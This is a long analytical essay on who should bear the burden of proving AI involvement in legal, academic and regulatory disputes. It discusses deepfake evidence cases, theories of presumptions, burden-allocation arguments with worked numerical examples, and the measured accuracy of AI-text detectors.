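# Who should bear the burden of proving AI involvement in legal and regulatory disputes

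## Burdens of proof and the disputes about AI involvement

The burden of proof is one party's duty to establish a contested fact. It matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the party who bears the burden then loses. Courts, regulators, universities and online platforms increasingly face disputes about AI involvement, that is, about whether an AI system produced or materially altered some content, or made or materially shaped a decision. A judge may need to know whether a threatening voicemail is genuine, or a university whether a student wrote an essay. Often nobody can prove the answer conclusively, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden.

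In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal court in Virginia ruled in March 2026 that a disputed audio recording was authentic. Burnley had settled harassment claims against his neighbours and the police, and his settlement with one neighbour, Walburn, barred him from contacting Walburn's employer. A man calling himself Tyrone Jackson then telephoned the employer with accusations about Walburn, who recognised the recorded voice as Burnley's. Burnley replied that the caller was someone else, or that somebody had used AI to clone his voice. *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (Berman, 2026) lists the evidence that decided the question: Burnley declined the judge's offer to let him swear that the voice was not his, Walburn had heard him speak before, and Burnley had sworn in an earlier affidavit that he had made nearly the same accusations to Walburn's previous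 employer. Walburn also argued that the caller knew where he parked his work truck (*Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims*, eDiscovery Today, 2026).

The outcome would have depended on who bore the burden of proof if Burnley had sworn he never made the call, no earlier accusations had existed, and the two men had seemed equally honest. The recording sounds like Burnley, but so would a good clone, so it would not settle the question. Walburn would lose if he had to prove that Burnley was the caller, whereas requiring Burnley to prove that the voice was a clone would leave him losing and owing Walburn's legal fees, as he did in the real case.

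A judge cannot find that a disputed fact is partly true. "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened," Lord Hoffmann said in the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), an English child-protection case. On his account, the only possible values are 0 and 1, and if the tribunal is left in doubt, the value is 0 and the party with the burden of proof loses on that fact.

Judges do sometimes find the evidence evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, claimed benefits for black lung disease, and the administrative judge found each side's evidence equally probative on whether he had the disease and whether it had disabled him. Ondecko won because the Department of Labor then had a "true doubt" rule, under which the claimant won a tie. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule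 down because a federal statute puts the burden of proof on whoever seeks the order, so the same medical evidence was no longer enough to win. Disputes about AI may produce more near-ties than lung disease does, since testing a file costs money that many parties lack. In the *Mendones* case, where the judge dismissed the suit over deepfaked exhibits, the court suspected further tampering but lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to check every item, according to Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?*.

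### Production, persuasion and the standard of proof

Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two different duties, which the *Greenwich Collieries* opinion distinguishes. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for an issue to deserve consideration. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A Massachusetts court made this distinction as early as 1833, explaining that once a party makes a sufficient initial case, the need to produce evidence passes to the other side, but the burden of persuasion ordinarily stays where it began.

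Many claims that a recording is a deepfake, meaning that it is synthetic or altered but passes for genuine, fail because the party making them does not produce supporting evidence. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa sexual abuse prosecution, the defence argued that AI could have fabricated a video of the crime. The state supreme court upheld the conviction in 2026. Defence counsel had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence about this video, as the attorney Evan Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*.

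How convinced the decision-maker must be is a separate matter, the standard of proof. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court laid out the American scheme:

- **Preponderance of the evidence** means more likely than not. It is the default in civil cases, and lets the parties "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion".
- **Clear and convincing evidence** applies where a statute or the Constitution demands it, and in rare cases of coercive government action, such as taking away a person's citizenship.
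- **Beyond reasonable doubt** binds the prosecution in criminal cases.

The workers in that case wanted their employer to meet the middle standard, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The Court refused to raise the standard for that reason. Whether control of the evidence should shift the burden of proof is a separate question.

The effect of allocating the burden of proof depends on the standard of proof. Let p be the judge's estimate of the probability that AI was involved, and let s be the standard expressed as a probability. If the party asserting AI involvement carries the burden, that party wins only when p exceeds s. If the party denying it carries the burden, the asserting party wins unless 1 − p exceeds s, which means it wins whenever p is at least 1 − s. The allocation therefore changes the result only when p lies between 1 − s and s. Under the preponderance standard,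 s is 0.5 and that range is a single point. Courts rarely assign a number to clear and convincing evidence, but if it means 0.75, the range runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

Taken literally, this means the burden matters in ordinary civil cases only when the evidence is exactly balanced, which almost never happens. I doubt that many judges reason this way. A judge who has heard nothing useful about a recording does not know whether the disputed fact is true and treats it as unproved, without assigning it a probability such as 0.5 or 0.48.

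### Presumptions, and what rebutting one does

A presumption is a rule that treats one fact as true once a party proves another, unless the other side rebuts it. North Dakota law, for example, presumed that a person who died of a gunshot wound had died by accident, so a life insurer had to prove suicide.

Suppose a legislature created a presumption that a photograph is genuine if its file carries an intact signed record of how a camera made it. The party offering the photograph (the proponent) shows the signed record. The party objecting to it (the opponent) calls an expert who testifies that a forger could have attached that record to a synthetic image. The jury finds the two sides equally believable. The outcome depends on which of two theories of presumptions the court applies.

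On the view attributed to the evidence scholar James Bradley Thayer, a presumption shifts only the burden of production. Once the opponent offers evidence from which a reasonable jury could find the photograph fake, the presumption disappears (the "bursting bubble"). The proponent must then persuade the jury that the photograph is genuine, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. On Edmund Morgan's view, the presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the opponent must persuade the jury that the photograph is fake and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

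American lawmakers debated this choice when drafting *Rule 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs presumptions in federal civil cases. The version the Supreme Court submitted followed Morgan, and its drafters rejected the bursting bubble because it gave presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect. The House of Representatives proposed a compromise in which jurors would weigh the presumption itself as evidence. The Senate objected that this would confuse jurors, and its version became law. Under that version, the opponent must produce rebuttal evidence, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it originally. The judge may still tell jurors that they can infer the presumed fact. Courts and commentators regard the rule as essentially Thayer's, according to the textbook chapter *Federal Rule 301*, although Congress can still enact a Morgan presumption in a particular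 statute. Florida uses both kinds of presumption, one of which can shift the burden of persuasion, according to the legal guide The Evidence Code.

A proposal for "a presumption of authenticity" or "a presumption of AI use" is incomplete until its drafter chooses a theory of presumptions. A burden-shifting rule is explicit that once one party makes an initial showing, the other must prove the opposite. Some draft American rules on deepfakes take this form.

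### Authenticity, reliability and weight

People arguing over AI evidence often confuse its authenticity, reliability and weight. Evidence is authentic if it is what its proponent claims it is. It is reliable if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results. Its weight is how much it should influence the decision-maker once it is admitted.

American courts set a low bar for authenticating evidence. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, illustrate it with a defamation suit over an email that the defendant denies writing. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it more likely than not that the defendant wrote the email. If so, the jury hears the evidence and decides who wrote it. In *USA v. Khalilian*, the defence said that a recording of threats could be a deepfake, and the prosecution proposed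 to call a witness who knew the defendant's voice. The law student Audrey Mitchell reports that the judge answered, "That's probably enough to get it in." Mitchell fairly objects that cloning software can reproduce a familiar voice.

A court can admit a recording under a lenient test, but the prosecution must still prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt. In *Amyda*, the victim identified her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the man's hand, and that was enough to put the video before the jury, even though police never recovered the device that recorded it. The jurors were free to give the video no weight.

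Reliability raises different problems, even when everyone agrees that AI was involved. Grossman and Grimm call a tool valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable in the narrow sense if it does so consistently; a ruler is consistent but is not a valid measure of weight. They avoid the word "accurate" because even a broken tool can sometimes give the right answer. In *State v. Puloka*, a murder case in Washington State, the defence offered a bystander's phone video that its expert had openly sharpened with AI software. The court excluded the enhanced version because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, and the expert admitted that he did not know how the developers had trained the AI.

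Grossman and Grimm call evidence of this sort acknowledged AI-generated evidence, as opposed to unacknowledged AI-generated evidence, which one party offers as genuine and the other claims was wholly or partly made by AI. *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*, a bench card (a checklist for trial judges) from the National Center for State Courts in the United States, similarly distinguishes disclosed enhancement from a contested claim of fabrication. The burden of proving AI involvement matters only for unacknowledged evidence. With acknowledged evidence, the parties agree that AI was involved, and the proponent must show that the output deserves trust.

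AI-made material can be unreliable even when its origin is disclosed. In *State v. Horcasitas*, the family of a man killed at a traffic light played an openly AI-made video at the killer's sentencing, in which the victim's likeness expressed forgiveness in words his sister had imagined. An Arizona appeals court vacated the 10.5-year sentence in September 2026. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that the judges found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented the sister's words as the victim's own.

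### Who asserts AI involvement, and who denies it

Disputes about AI involvement look alike from a distance, but the parties change places from one setting to the next.

| Dispute | Who asserts AI involvement | Who denies it | Who usually holds the records | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording or document challenged as a deepfake | The opponent of the evidence | The proponent | The proponent, or a third party who made the recording | Admission of the item, often the verdict |
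| Prosecution for making a deepfake | The prosecutor | The defendant | The defendant and the AI service | Conviction |
| Accusation of AI-written coursework | The university | The student | The student (drafts, version history) | Grade, degree, reputation |
| Court filing suspected of AI use | The judge or the other side | The lawyer or litigant who filed it | The filer | Sanctions, credibility |
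| Online content with a missing or wrong AI label | The platform or a regulator | The person who posted it | The creator and the AI service | Removal, lost income, fines |
| Decision on credit, work or benefits | The person affected | The company or agency | The company or agency | Rights to an explanation or human review |
| Copyright or patent claim | The registering office or an accused infringer | The claimed author or inventor | The author or inventor | Whether the right exists |

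In most of these disputes, the party denying AI involvement also holds the best records. A student has the drafts and a lender has its decision logs, while the other side sees only the finished essay or the refusal letter. Recordings are the main exception, because the party offering a leaked clip as evidence may have received it from a stranger and know no more about its origin than the opponent does.

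In several of these disputes, one party needs to show that AI was *not* involved: the student, the photographer whose real picture a platform has labelled synthetic, the lender who says an employee made the decision, or the novelist registering a copyright. A single chatbot log may prove that AI wrote a passage, but to prove that it didn't, the author has to account for the whole writing process, and few people keep records of that.

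Mistakes about whether media is AI-generated happen in both directions. Grossman and Grimm recount how a Maryland high school principal was placed on leave after a recording of him making racist remarks spread online. He denied making them, and investigators later traced the fake to the school's athletic director. In Pennsylvania, a mother was accused of sending deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals, but the images turned out to be real. A court convicted her of harassment over the messages that carried them, but by then the deepfake accusation had brought her death threats. Prosecutors who must prove fakery can also fail, as in New Hampshire's first deepfake prosecution, where a jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in 2026. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap as Canada weighs AI-era legal risks* (Sandle, 2026) treats the verdict as a sign of how hard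 AI generation is to prove.

### How much AI counts

AI involvement is often a matter of degree, not the yes-or-no fact assumed so far. A student may accept a spelling correction, ask a chatbot to smooth a clumsy paragraph, or submit an essay that the chatbot wrote from the title alone. The *Puloka* video began as a real recording of a shooting, and software then added detail that the phone had not captured. Forensic experts found AI-generated content in the Maryland recording and signs that a human had edited it afterwards.

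A rule about AI involvement has to state how much AI use counts, and extreme thresholds work badly. A rule that counts any use would cover text that was only spell-checked, while one that counts only wholly generated content would not cover a genuine phone call into which someone had inserted a cloned "yes". The threshold also affects how hard the burden of proof is to meet. A writer would find it almost impossible to prove that no AI touched a text, and an accuser who must prove that AI wrote all of it fails if the writer can point to one sentence they wrote themselves.

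"Materially" is the usual compromise, but people can reasonably disagree about what it covers. One way to narrow the disagreement is to ask whether the AI changed the feature in dispute. In a recording, that feature is who speaks and what they say. The appeals court in *Horcasitas* examined a video at this level of detail, accepting its genuine footage and rejecting its synthetic speech. In coursework, the feature depends on what the teacher is assessing, so a grammar tool that is harmless in a history essay may defeat the purpose of a language exam. Decisions about people are harder to classify. A loan officer may personally sign every refusal but follow a program's score each time, and a rule based only on whether a human took part would count those refusals as human decisions.

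## Reasons for placing the burden on one party or the other

Even a rule that defines exactly how much AI use counts must also determine which party loses when nobody can show what happened. Cleary (1959), in *Presuming and Pleading*, complained that American courts rarely gave a satisfying reason for placing the burden on one party, although considerations of policy, fairness and probability seemed to lie behind their decisions. He thought that none of these gave a complete working rule. Lawyers and economists have since developed these considerations into more exact arguments, which often favour opposite parties in disputes about AI involvement.

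### Whoever asserts must prove

By tradition, a person who asks a court to change something has to show why it should. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents challenged a school district's education plan for their son, who had learning disabilities. The governing statute did not mention the burden of persuasion, so the U.S. Supreme Court placed it on the parents as the party seeking relief. Making claimants prove their claims also screens out weak ones, as Sanchirico argues in *The Burden of Proof*, because claimants can start a costly process partly at other people's expense and usually know better than the court whether their claims are any good.

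If the party making a claim must prove it, a university must prove that a student used AI, and a person refused a loan must prove that software made the decision. This principle gives no clear answer about a disputed recording, because the proponent says it is genuine and the opponent says it is fake. A model jury instruction in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) leaves the burden of authentication with the proponent and invites jurors to consider watermark checks and signed provenance records.

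Who counts as the asserting party can depend on how a rule happens to be worded. Cleary compares two American statutes on dog bites. Massachusetts made owners liable unless the victim was trespassing or teasing the dog, and its courts required a two-year-old to prove that he had not teased it. Kentucky stated the owner's liability first and listed the exceptions in a separate clause, so a victim there needed to allege only that the defendant's dog had bitten him. Cleary doubts that anyone intended the difference. The wording of a university's rule could have the same effect. "Students may submit only work they wrote themselves" suggests that the student asserts authorship, whereas "students may not submit AI-written work" suggests that the university asserts AI use.

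In *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, Hay challenges the tradition of placing the burden on the plaintiff. He observes that it takes two parties to start a lawsuit, since the defendant could have given the plaintiff what she asked for. A plaintiff who knows her claim is bad also has no reason to take it to trial. If all plaintiffs knew the merits of their claims and all cases went to trial, only good claims would reach the court, which could then save everyone the expense of proof by letting plaintiffs win unless defendants proved otherwise.

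Hay then relaxes those two assumptions, which restores the usual allocation. Disputes about AI show why the assumptions need relaxing. A teacher who suspects that AI wrote an essay does not know whether it did, so the accusation is weak evidence. Parties can also exploit the cost of proof. In Hay's example, a claim is worth 100 and presenting the evidence costs 25, so a defendant who must disprove a baseless claim would pay up to 25 to settle it. Similarly, a litigant who knows that a recording is genuine could call it a deepfake and extract a concession from a proponent who would otherwise have to hire an expert.

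### The difficulty of proving a negative

A writer who has to prove that she did not use AI must account for the whole writing process. People often say that nobody should have to prove a negative. Cleary dismisses this as a play on words, because almost any proposition has a positive and a negative form. For example, "the plaintiff took ordinary care" means the same as "the plaintiff was not careless". He is right about the grammar, but rewording the writer's denial as "she wrote every sentence herself" does not reduce what she has to account for.

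Who should bear the burden depends on whether the disputed activity would have left a record. The International Court of Justice relied on this reasoning in its 2010 *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* judgment. Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had arrested and expelled a Guinean businessman without the procedural guarantees he was owed. The court held that the claimant's burden is not absolute, and that a claimant cannot generally be expected to prove that an authority failed to follow a procedure, because an authority that did follow it can normally produce the documents. A lender that says an employee reviewed an application is in a similar position, since a real review would normally leave a record. The same reasoning does not apply to someone who writes a poem on the back of an envelope, because that leaves no record except the poem.

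AI users may find authorship easier to prove than people who work by hand. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) proposes a method by which someone who made a picture with an image generator can show that it is theirs. The method relies on the user's control over the generation process. An adjudicator calculates the probability that a claim of authorship is false, and someone who painted a watercolour has no equivalent calculation to offer.

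Assigning a burden of proof that nobody could meet decides the case against the party who bears it. In *Summers v. Tice*, which Cleary discusses, two hunters fired at the same bird with identical shot, and one of them hit a companion in the eye. The court required each hunter to prove that his own shot had not caused the injury, which neither could do. That may be fair when an injured man faces two careless defendants. Requiring a writer without drafts to prove that she used no AI would also decide the case against her, even though she may not have been careless.

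### Access to the evidence

A more promising argument is that the burden should fall on whoever can produce the evidence at the least expense. American courts usually make a debtor prove payment, since the debtor can show a receipt. In tax deficiency cases, the taxpayer generally has to prove the disputed figures, even though the government is seeking the money. In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) explain both rules this way. They add that a right to demand the other side's documents does not remove the difference in expense, because a plaintiff may have to search piles of irrelevant files that the defendant could have sorted in minutes.

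Access to evidence also affects what a court can infer when a defendant produces none. Suppose that both parties know what the evidence shows, that it is decisive, and that the court will rule against the defendant if it sees nothing. A defendant with good evidence would produce it, so if the defendant produces nothing, the court can infer that the evidence is bad. This reasoning works for a company whose system automatically records who opened a file, for how long, and what they changed, but it works poorly for a student, since an honest one may have no drafts to show.

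The argument from access therefore supports a burden on parties who hold decisive records, but not on everyone who was present when the work was done. Courts do not apply it consistently even in ordinary cases. Cleary notes that a person accused of wrongdoing usually knows most about it, yet the plaintiff has to prove it. In *Schaffer*, the parents argued that the school district knew more than they did, and the Supreme Court called this their most plausible argument before rejecting it. The Court reasoned that the school had no unique informational advantage because parents could already inspect its records and obtain an independent evaluation at public expense. Education Week's *The Supreme Court and the IDEA* (2005) reported that Justice Ginsburg dissented, citing the school's better access to information and the care it would take if it had to justify its plans.

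The Court also remarked that very few cases would be in equipoise, that is, evenly balanced, but *Schaffer* itself was one. The administrative judge first called the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the school. After a federal court moved the burden to the school, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents.

Shared evidence and a paid expert could serve the same purpose in AI disputes that they were meant to serve in *Schaffer*. A person refused a benefit by an automated system could be given the decision logs and an expert to interpret them, while still bearing the burden of persuasion. Another possibility is to split the burden of production. Wright (2022), a legal scholar, argues that nothing in logic or policy prevents two parties from bearing it on the same issue at the same time. A university might have to produce its basis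 for suspecting that a student used AI, while the student produces any existing drafts. As Wright recognises, both parties cannot lose if neither produces anything, so a rule for that case is still necessary.

Legislators face a related choice about whether users or providers must disclose AI involvement. The company that runs an image generator can mark every picture it produces, but the user knows where a picture went and what happened to it afterwards. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of legislative documents, found 26 that put the duty to disclose on users and 14 that put it on providers.

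### The less probable story

When there is no evidence, a court makes the fewest mistakes by assuming whatever is usually true. American courts presume that a mailed letter reached its addressee and that a person who made a will was sane. Most family photographs and witnesses' voicemails are genuine, so on this argument the person who claims that one is fake should carry the burden of proof.

The difficulty is choosing which cases to count. Cleary thought that litigated cases were a better guide than all cases. Most bills get paid, as Cleary points out, which might suggest that a creditor should have to prove nonpayment. But few people sue over paid bills, so most of the bills that reach court are probably unpaid. Likewise, AI may have written few of the essays in a course but a large share of those that teachers refer to a misconduct panel.

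The rule also affects which disputes arise. If the party offering a recording had to prove it genuine whenever an opponent called it fake, more people would call genuine recordings fake, and the share of actual fakes among disputed recordings would fall. If lawmakers based a presumption on how often disputed recordings had been fake in the past, adopting it could make that figure out of date.

Hay and Spier combine probability with access in one formula. They use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production, and want the party whose expected cost of presenting evidence is lower to bear it. In a dispute over whether a text is AI-made, let Y be whatever the decision-maker already knows, such as a detector's warning. The accuser should bear the burden if:

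P(Y if AI-made) × P(AI-made) × accuser's cost < P(Y if human-made) × P(human-made) × maker's cost

In their illustration, 10% of defendants broke the law and the plaintiff's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's. The left side contains 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 and the right side 0.9, so the plaintiff should bear the burden unless Y is more than six times as probable when the defendant broke the law as when he did not (a likelihood ratio above six).

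On the same figures, an essay writer would bear the burden only once the evidence of AI use had a likelihood ratio above six. A teacher's feeling that the prose sounds artificial will rarely be that strong. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that people on average do not distinguish AI-made from human-made content reliably better than chance, and do worse with text than with images or voices. A feeling that arises about equally often with both kinds of essay has a likelihood ratio near one. Detection software may provide stronger evidence.

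If an applicant would have to spend 20 times as much as a lender to find out how the lender reached a decision, the threshold falls from 6 to 0.45, so the lender should produce its evidence even before anything suspicious appears. The formula has a serious weakness in these disputes, however, because Hay and Spier assume that both parties have access to evidence that settles the question, and they aim to avoid paying for it twice. Where no such evidence exists, the aim has to be to limit wrong outcomes.

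### The costlier error

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, compares courts with doctors. A doctor deciding whether to operate considers how much the operation would help a sick patient and how much it would harm a healthy one, not just whether the disease is more than 50% likely. Kaplow thinks legal rules should weigh errors in the same way. Failing to hold wrongdoers liable weakens deterrence, while holding innocent people liable discourages harmless or useful conduct, an effect he calls chilling. He writes about how strong the evidence must be and leaves ties to other writers, but the choice of who loses when the evidence is inconclusive also affects deterrence and chilling.

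Presuming that disputed work is AI-made could discourage people who write unusually polished prose or take unusually striking photographs, and might deter students from using tools their teachers allow. Presuming that it is human-made lets anyone who leaves no trace of using AI do so freely.

Whether the accused should get the benefit of the doubt depends on how the harm of punishing an innocent person compares with the harm of clearing a guilty one, not simply on how high the stakes are. Kaplow argues that higher stakes can make both errors worse, and if both worsen in the same proportion, the comparison between them does not change. Expelling an honest nursing student would be a grave mistake, but so would qualifying a nurse who could not work out a dose without a chatbot.

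### Encouraging people to keep records

Who bears the burden can also change how much evidence exists, because a presumption against a person who could make a record gives that person a reason to make one. *Access to Evidence in Private International Law* (Parisi, Pi and Guerra, 2022) gives the example of a driver deciding whether to spend $1,000 on a dashboard camera, with $10,000 at stake if there is an accident. If the driver is presumed negligent, a careful driver loses 50% of the time without footage and 20% of the time with it, so the camera is worth $3,000. If the driver is presumed careful, footage lowers the risk of losing only from 20% to 10%, so the camera is worth only the $1,000 it costs.

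This incentive weakens if the other side can demand the footage. A negligent driver's risk of losing then rises from 70% without a camera to 90% with one, which adds $2,000 to the camera's cost. Parisi and colleagues conclude that the driver would be indifferent about buying it. However, their calculation leaves out their assumption that the driver is equally likely to have been careful or negligent. Including it gives an expected saving of $1,500 and an expected cost of $2,000, so the driver would not buy a camera.

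A student knows in advance whether she intends to use a chatbot, whereas a driver does not know whether he will drive carelessly. A dishonest student therefore has good reason not to keep a version history that the university can inspect, though an honest one has little to fear from it. A company is more like the driver, since its logs may reveal a fault it has not yet discovered. If its opponents can obtain every log, it may record less unless the law requires those records. Parisi and colleagues warn that such requirements tend to fall behind the technology.

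Creating evidence for a future dispute can harm other people. Parchomovsky and Stein (2010), in *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior*, give the example of doctors who order unnecessary and sometimes harmful tests to show that they were thorough. They accept that such evidence also makes courts more accurate, sometimes by enough to outweigh its drawbacks. A lender could likewise pay an employee to click "approve" on every automated decision only to create evidence of human involvement.

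Encouraging parties to keep records is also different from encouraging them to behave well. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, concludes that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the *other* party bears the burden. He notes that the law often allocates the burden this way. For example, an injured person has to prove the defendant's negligence, and the defendant has to prove that the injured person was careless too. If a university wants to discourage AI-written essays, his result would put the burden on the university, as is usual. If a regulator wants lenders to use human reviewers, his result would put the burden on the applicant, who has the least access to the evidence.

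### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 items are in dispute, 100 made by AI and 900 by people, and nobody has decisive evidence in 40% of the disputes. If such evidence is missing equally often for both kinds of item, 40 AI-made items and 360 human-made items remain unresolved.

Presuming that unresolved items are human-made produces 40 errors, all AI-made items that pass as human, while presuming that they are AI-made produces 360, all against honest makers. But the second presumption may lead honest makers to keep records. If only 30 of the 900 then failed to prove their case, the number of errors would fall to 30, though all 900 would have the work of keeping records.

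The comparison changes when one error is worse than the other. In this table the cheaper error costs one unit.

| Cost of the errors | Presume human | Presume AI, no extra records | Presume AI, honest makers keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cost 1 | 40 | 360 | 30, plus the records |
| Wrongly treating human work as AI-made costs 5 | 40 | 1,800 | 150, plus the records |
| Wrongly treating AI-made work as human costs 10 | 400 | 360 | 30, plus the records |

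Without extra records, presuming that an item is AI-made is better only if missing an AI-made item does more than nine times as much harm as wronging an honest maker, because honest makers outnumber the others nine to one. With free records, the presumption is better unless wronging an honest maker does at least a third more harm than missing an AI-made item.

Records cost something to keep. If each error costs $900, avoiding ten errors saves $9,000, or $10 for each of the 900 honest makers. A version history that a word processor saves automatically costs less than that, while filming oneself at work costs more. But makers do not know whose work will be disputed, so the amount worth spending on records is much lower. If one item in 100 leads to a dispute, 90,000 honest makers have to keep records to prepare for 900 disputes, and the benefit is 10 cents each.

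Keeping records cuts an honest maker's chance of losing a dispute from 40% to about 3%. With a 1% chance of a dispute and $900 at stake, that is worth about $3.30 to the maker, or 33 times the benefit to everyone together. The presumption would therefore push honest makers into precautions that cost more than the errors they prevent.

The example also assumes that records are truthful. Someone could retype a chatbot's answer slowly and produce a convincing history of drafts. If more than 10 of the 40 unresolved AI users did this, a presumption of AI use would again produce more errors than a presumption of human authorship.

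### When each default does better

Presuming that a person made the work is the better rule when most unresolved cases involve human-made work, a false finding of AI use does at least as much harm as a missed one, and ordinary work leaves no reliable record of how it was made. Coursework and personal writing usually meet these conditions.

Presuming AI involvement works better where AI is common among the disputed items and the party denying it can log its own operations cheaply. Suppose software alone made 700 of 1,000 disputed credit refusals, and 40% of each kind remain unresolved. Presuming a human decision produces 280 errors, while presuming a machine decision produces 120, even if no lender improves its logs. Lenders can also spread the cost of a logging system over every application they handle. The same presumption might suit content where one mistake is exceptionally harmful, such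 as a forged emergency warning, if the genuine source could easily verify its own messages.

It matters who suffers the errors, as well as how many there are. The 30 honest makers who cannot prove their case are probably not a random selection. They may share a computer, write by hand or use free software that saves no history. If 90 of the 900 honest makers work this way and all 30 losses fall on them, one in three of them loses, and none of the other 810 does. Presuming that works are human-made would have protected all 900, so a rule that cuts errors from 40 to 30 can still be the worse choice.

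The cost of hiring experts raises a similar problem, and poverty can count against either default. According to Hay, a party presents evidence only if the chance of winning multiplied by the amount at stake exceeds the cost of presenting it. A student who values a grade at $2,000 would not hire a $3,000 expert even if she were certain to win. A tenant rejected by a screening program might have to pay $20,000 to have it examined, with far less at stake. Putting the burden on the accuser protects the student and defeats the tenant, while putting it on the accused does the reverse. Free access to records and to an independent expert would help them both, whoever bears the burden of persuasion.

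## What detectors, watermarks and records can prove

Any finding, whether from detection software or the files on a phone, has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the finding is if the item is AI-made than if it is human-made. If a detector flags 95% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1% of human-made ones, the ratio for a flag is 95. In Hay and Spier's example, a ratio above six was enough to require an essay writer to produce her own evidence, so this flag would be more than enough. Whether it justifies finding against her depends on how common AI-made essays are.

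### The base rate

If AI wrote 5% of 10,000 essays, and a detector flags 475 of the 500 AI-made essays and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, then 83% of the flagged essays are AI-made. If AI wrote only 1%, the same detector flags 95 of the 100 AI-made essays and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so 49% of the flagged essays are AI-made. In general, the odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

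A probability of 83% meets the preponderance standard. It would also meet the clear and convincing standard if that standard is set at 75%, but not proof beyond reasonable doubt. This flag alone raises the probability above 50% if AI wrote more than about 1% of the essays, above 75% if it wrote more than about 3%, and above 95% if it wrote more than about 17%.

Usually nobody knows the base rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) offers one of the few estimates. The study ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The detector flagged 29% of the 2025 essays as AI-written, although the programme forbids this. With a base rate of 30%, a flag from the imaginary detector would mean a 98% probability of AI use. But an accuser who relies on that figure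 is partly arguing that an applicant cheated because other applicants did.

A clean result is also evidence against AI involvement. The hypothetical detector passes 5% of AI-made items and 99% of human-made ones, so a pass divides the odds of AI involvement by about 20. This holds only if the detector catches 95% of the kind of item in dispute.

### Text detectors

Some text detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, given the words before it. Language models tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat very predictable text as AI-made. Others are classifiers, which developers train on large collections of human and AI text to tell the two apart. Both kinds measure style, and a person may write in a style that the software associates with AI.

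Early detectors were inaccurate. By OpenAI's own figures, the classifier it released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, a likelihood ratio of about 3. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Also in 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but almost none by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, links the errors to the TOEFL essays' limited and therefore predictable vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich that vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer essays, so an honest writer could have avoided suspicion by using AI.

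Commercial detectors have improved a great deal since then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them and a free one on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and on matching passages from four AI models. At a cut-off score of 0.5, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages, OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. GPTZero missed at most 3% of any model's passages, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 140. OriginalityAI wrongly flagged fewer human passages than GPTZero but missed 37% of the passages by one model, Claude Opus 4. The free detector, RoBERTa, flagged 95% of the human passages and at least 98% of the AI ones, so a flag from it is almost no evidence that AI wrote a passage.

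Free detectors still vary widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing service before ChatGPT existed. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and one simple method flagged all of them. After a human editor had corrected the English, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose to 32%, while MAGE's fell from 17% to 8%. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero made more errors on international master's applicants than on American ones. These applicants probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates, so the result may not hold for beginners.

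A detector that produces no false positives in a test may still produce some in use. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 research abstracts from 2013–15, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports the same for 200 human texts. If a test finds no errors in n trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), which is 1% for the abstracts and 1.5% for the other texts. The larger sample in Jabarian and Imas lowers this limit for Pangram to about 0.15%, but only for the kinds of writing they used.

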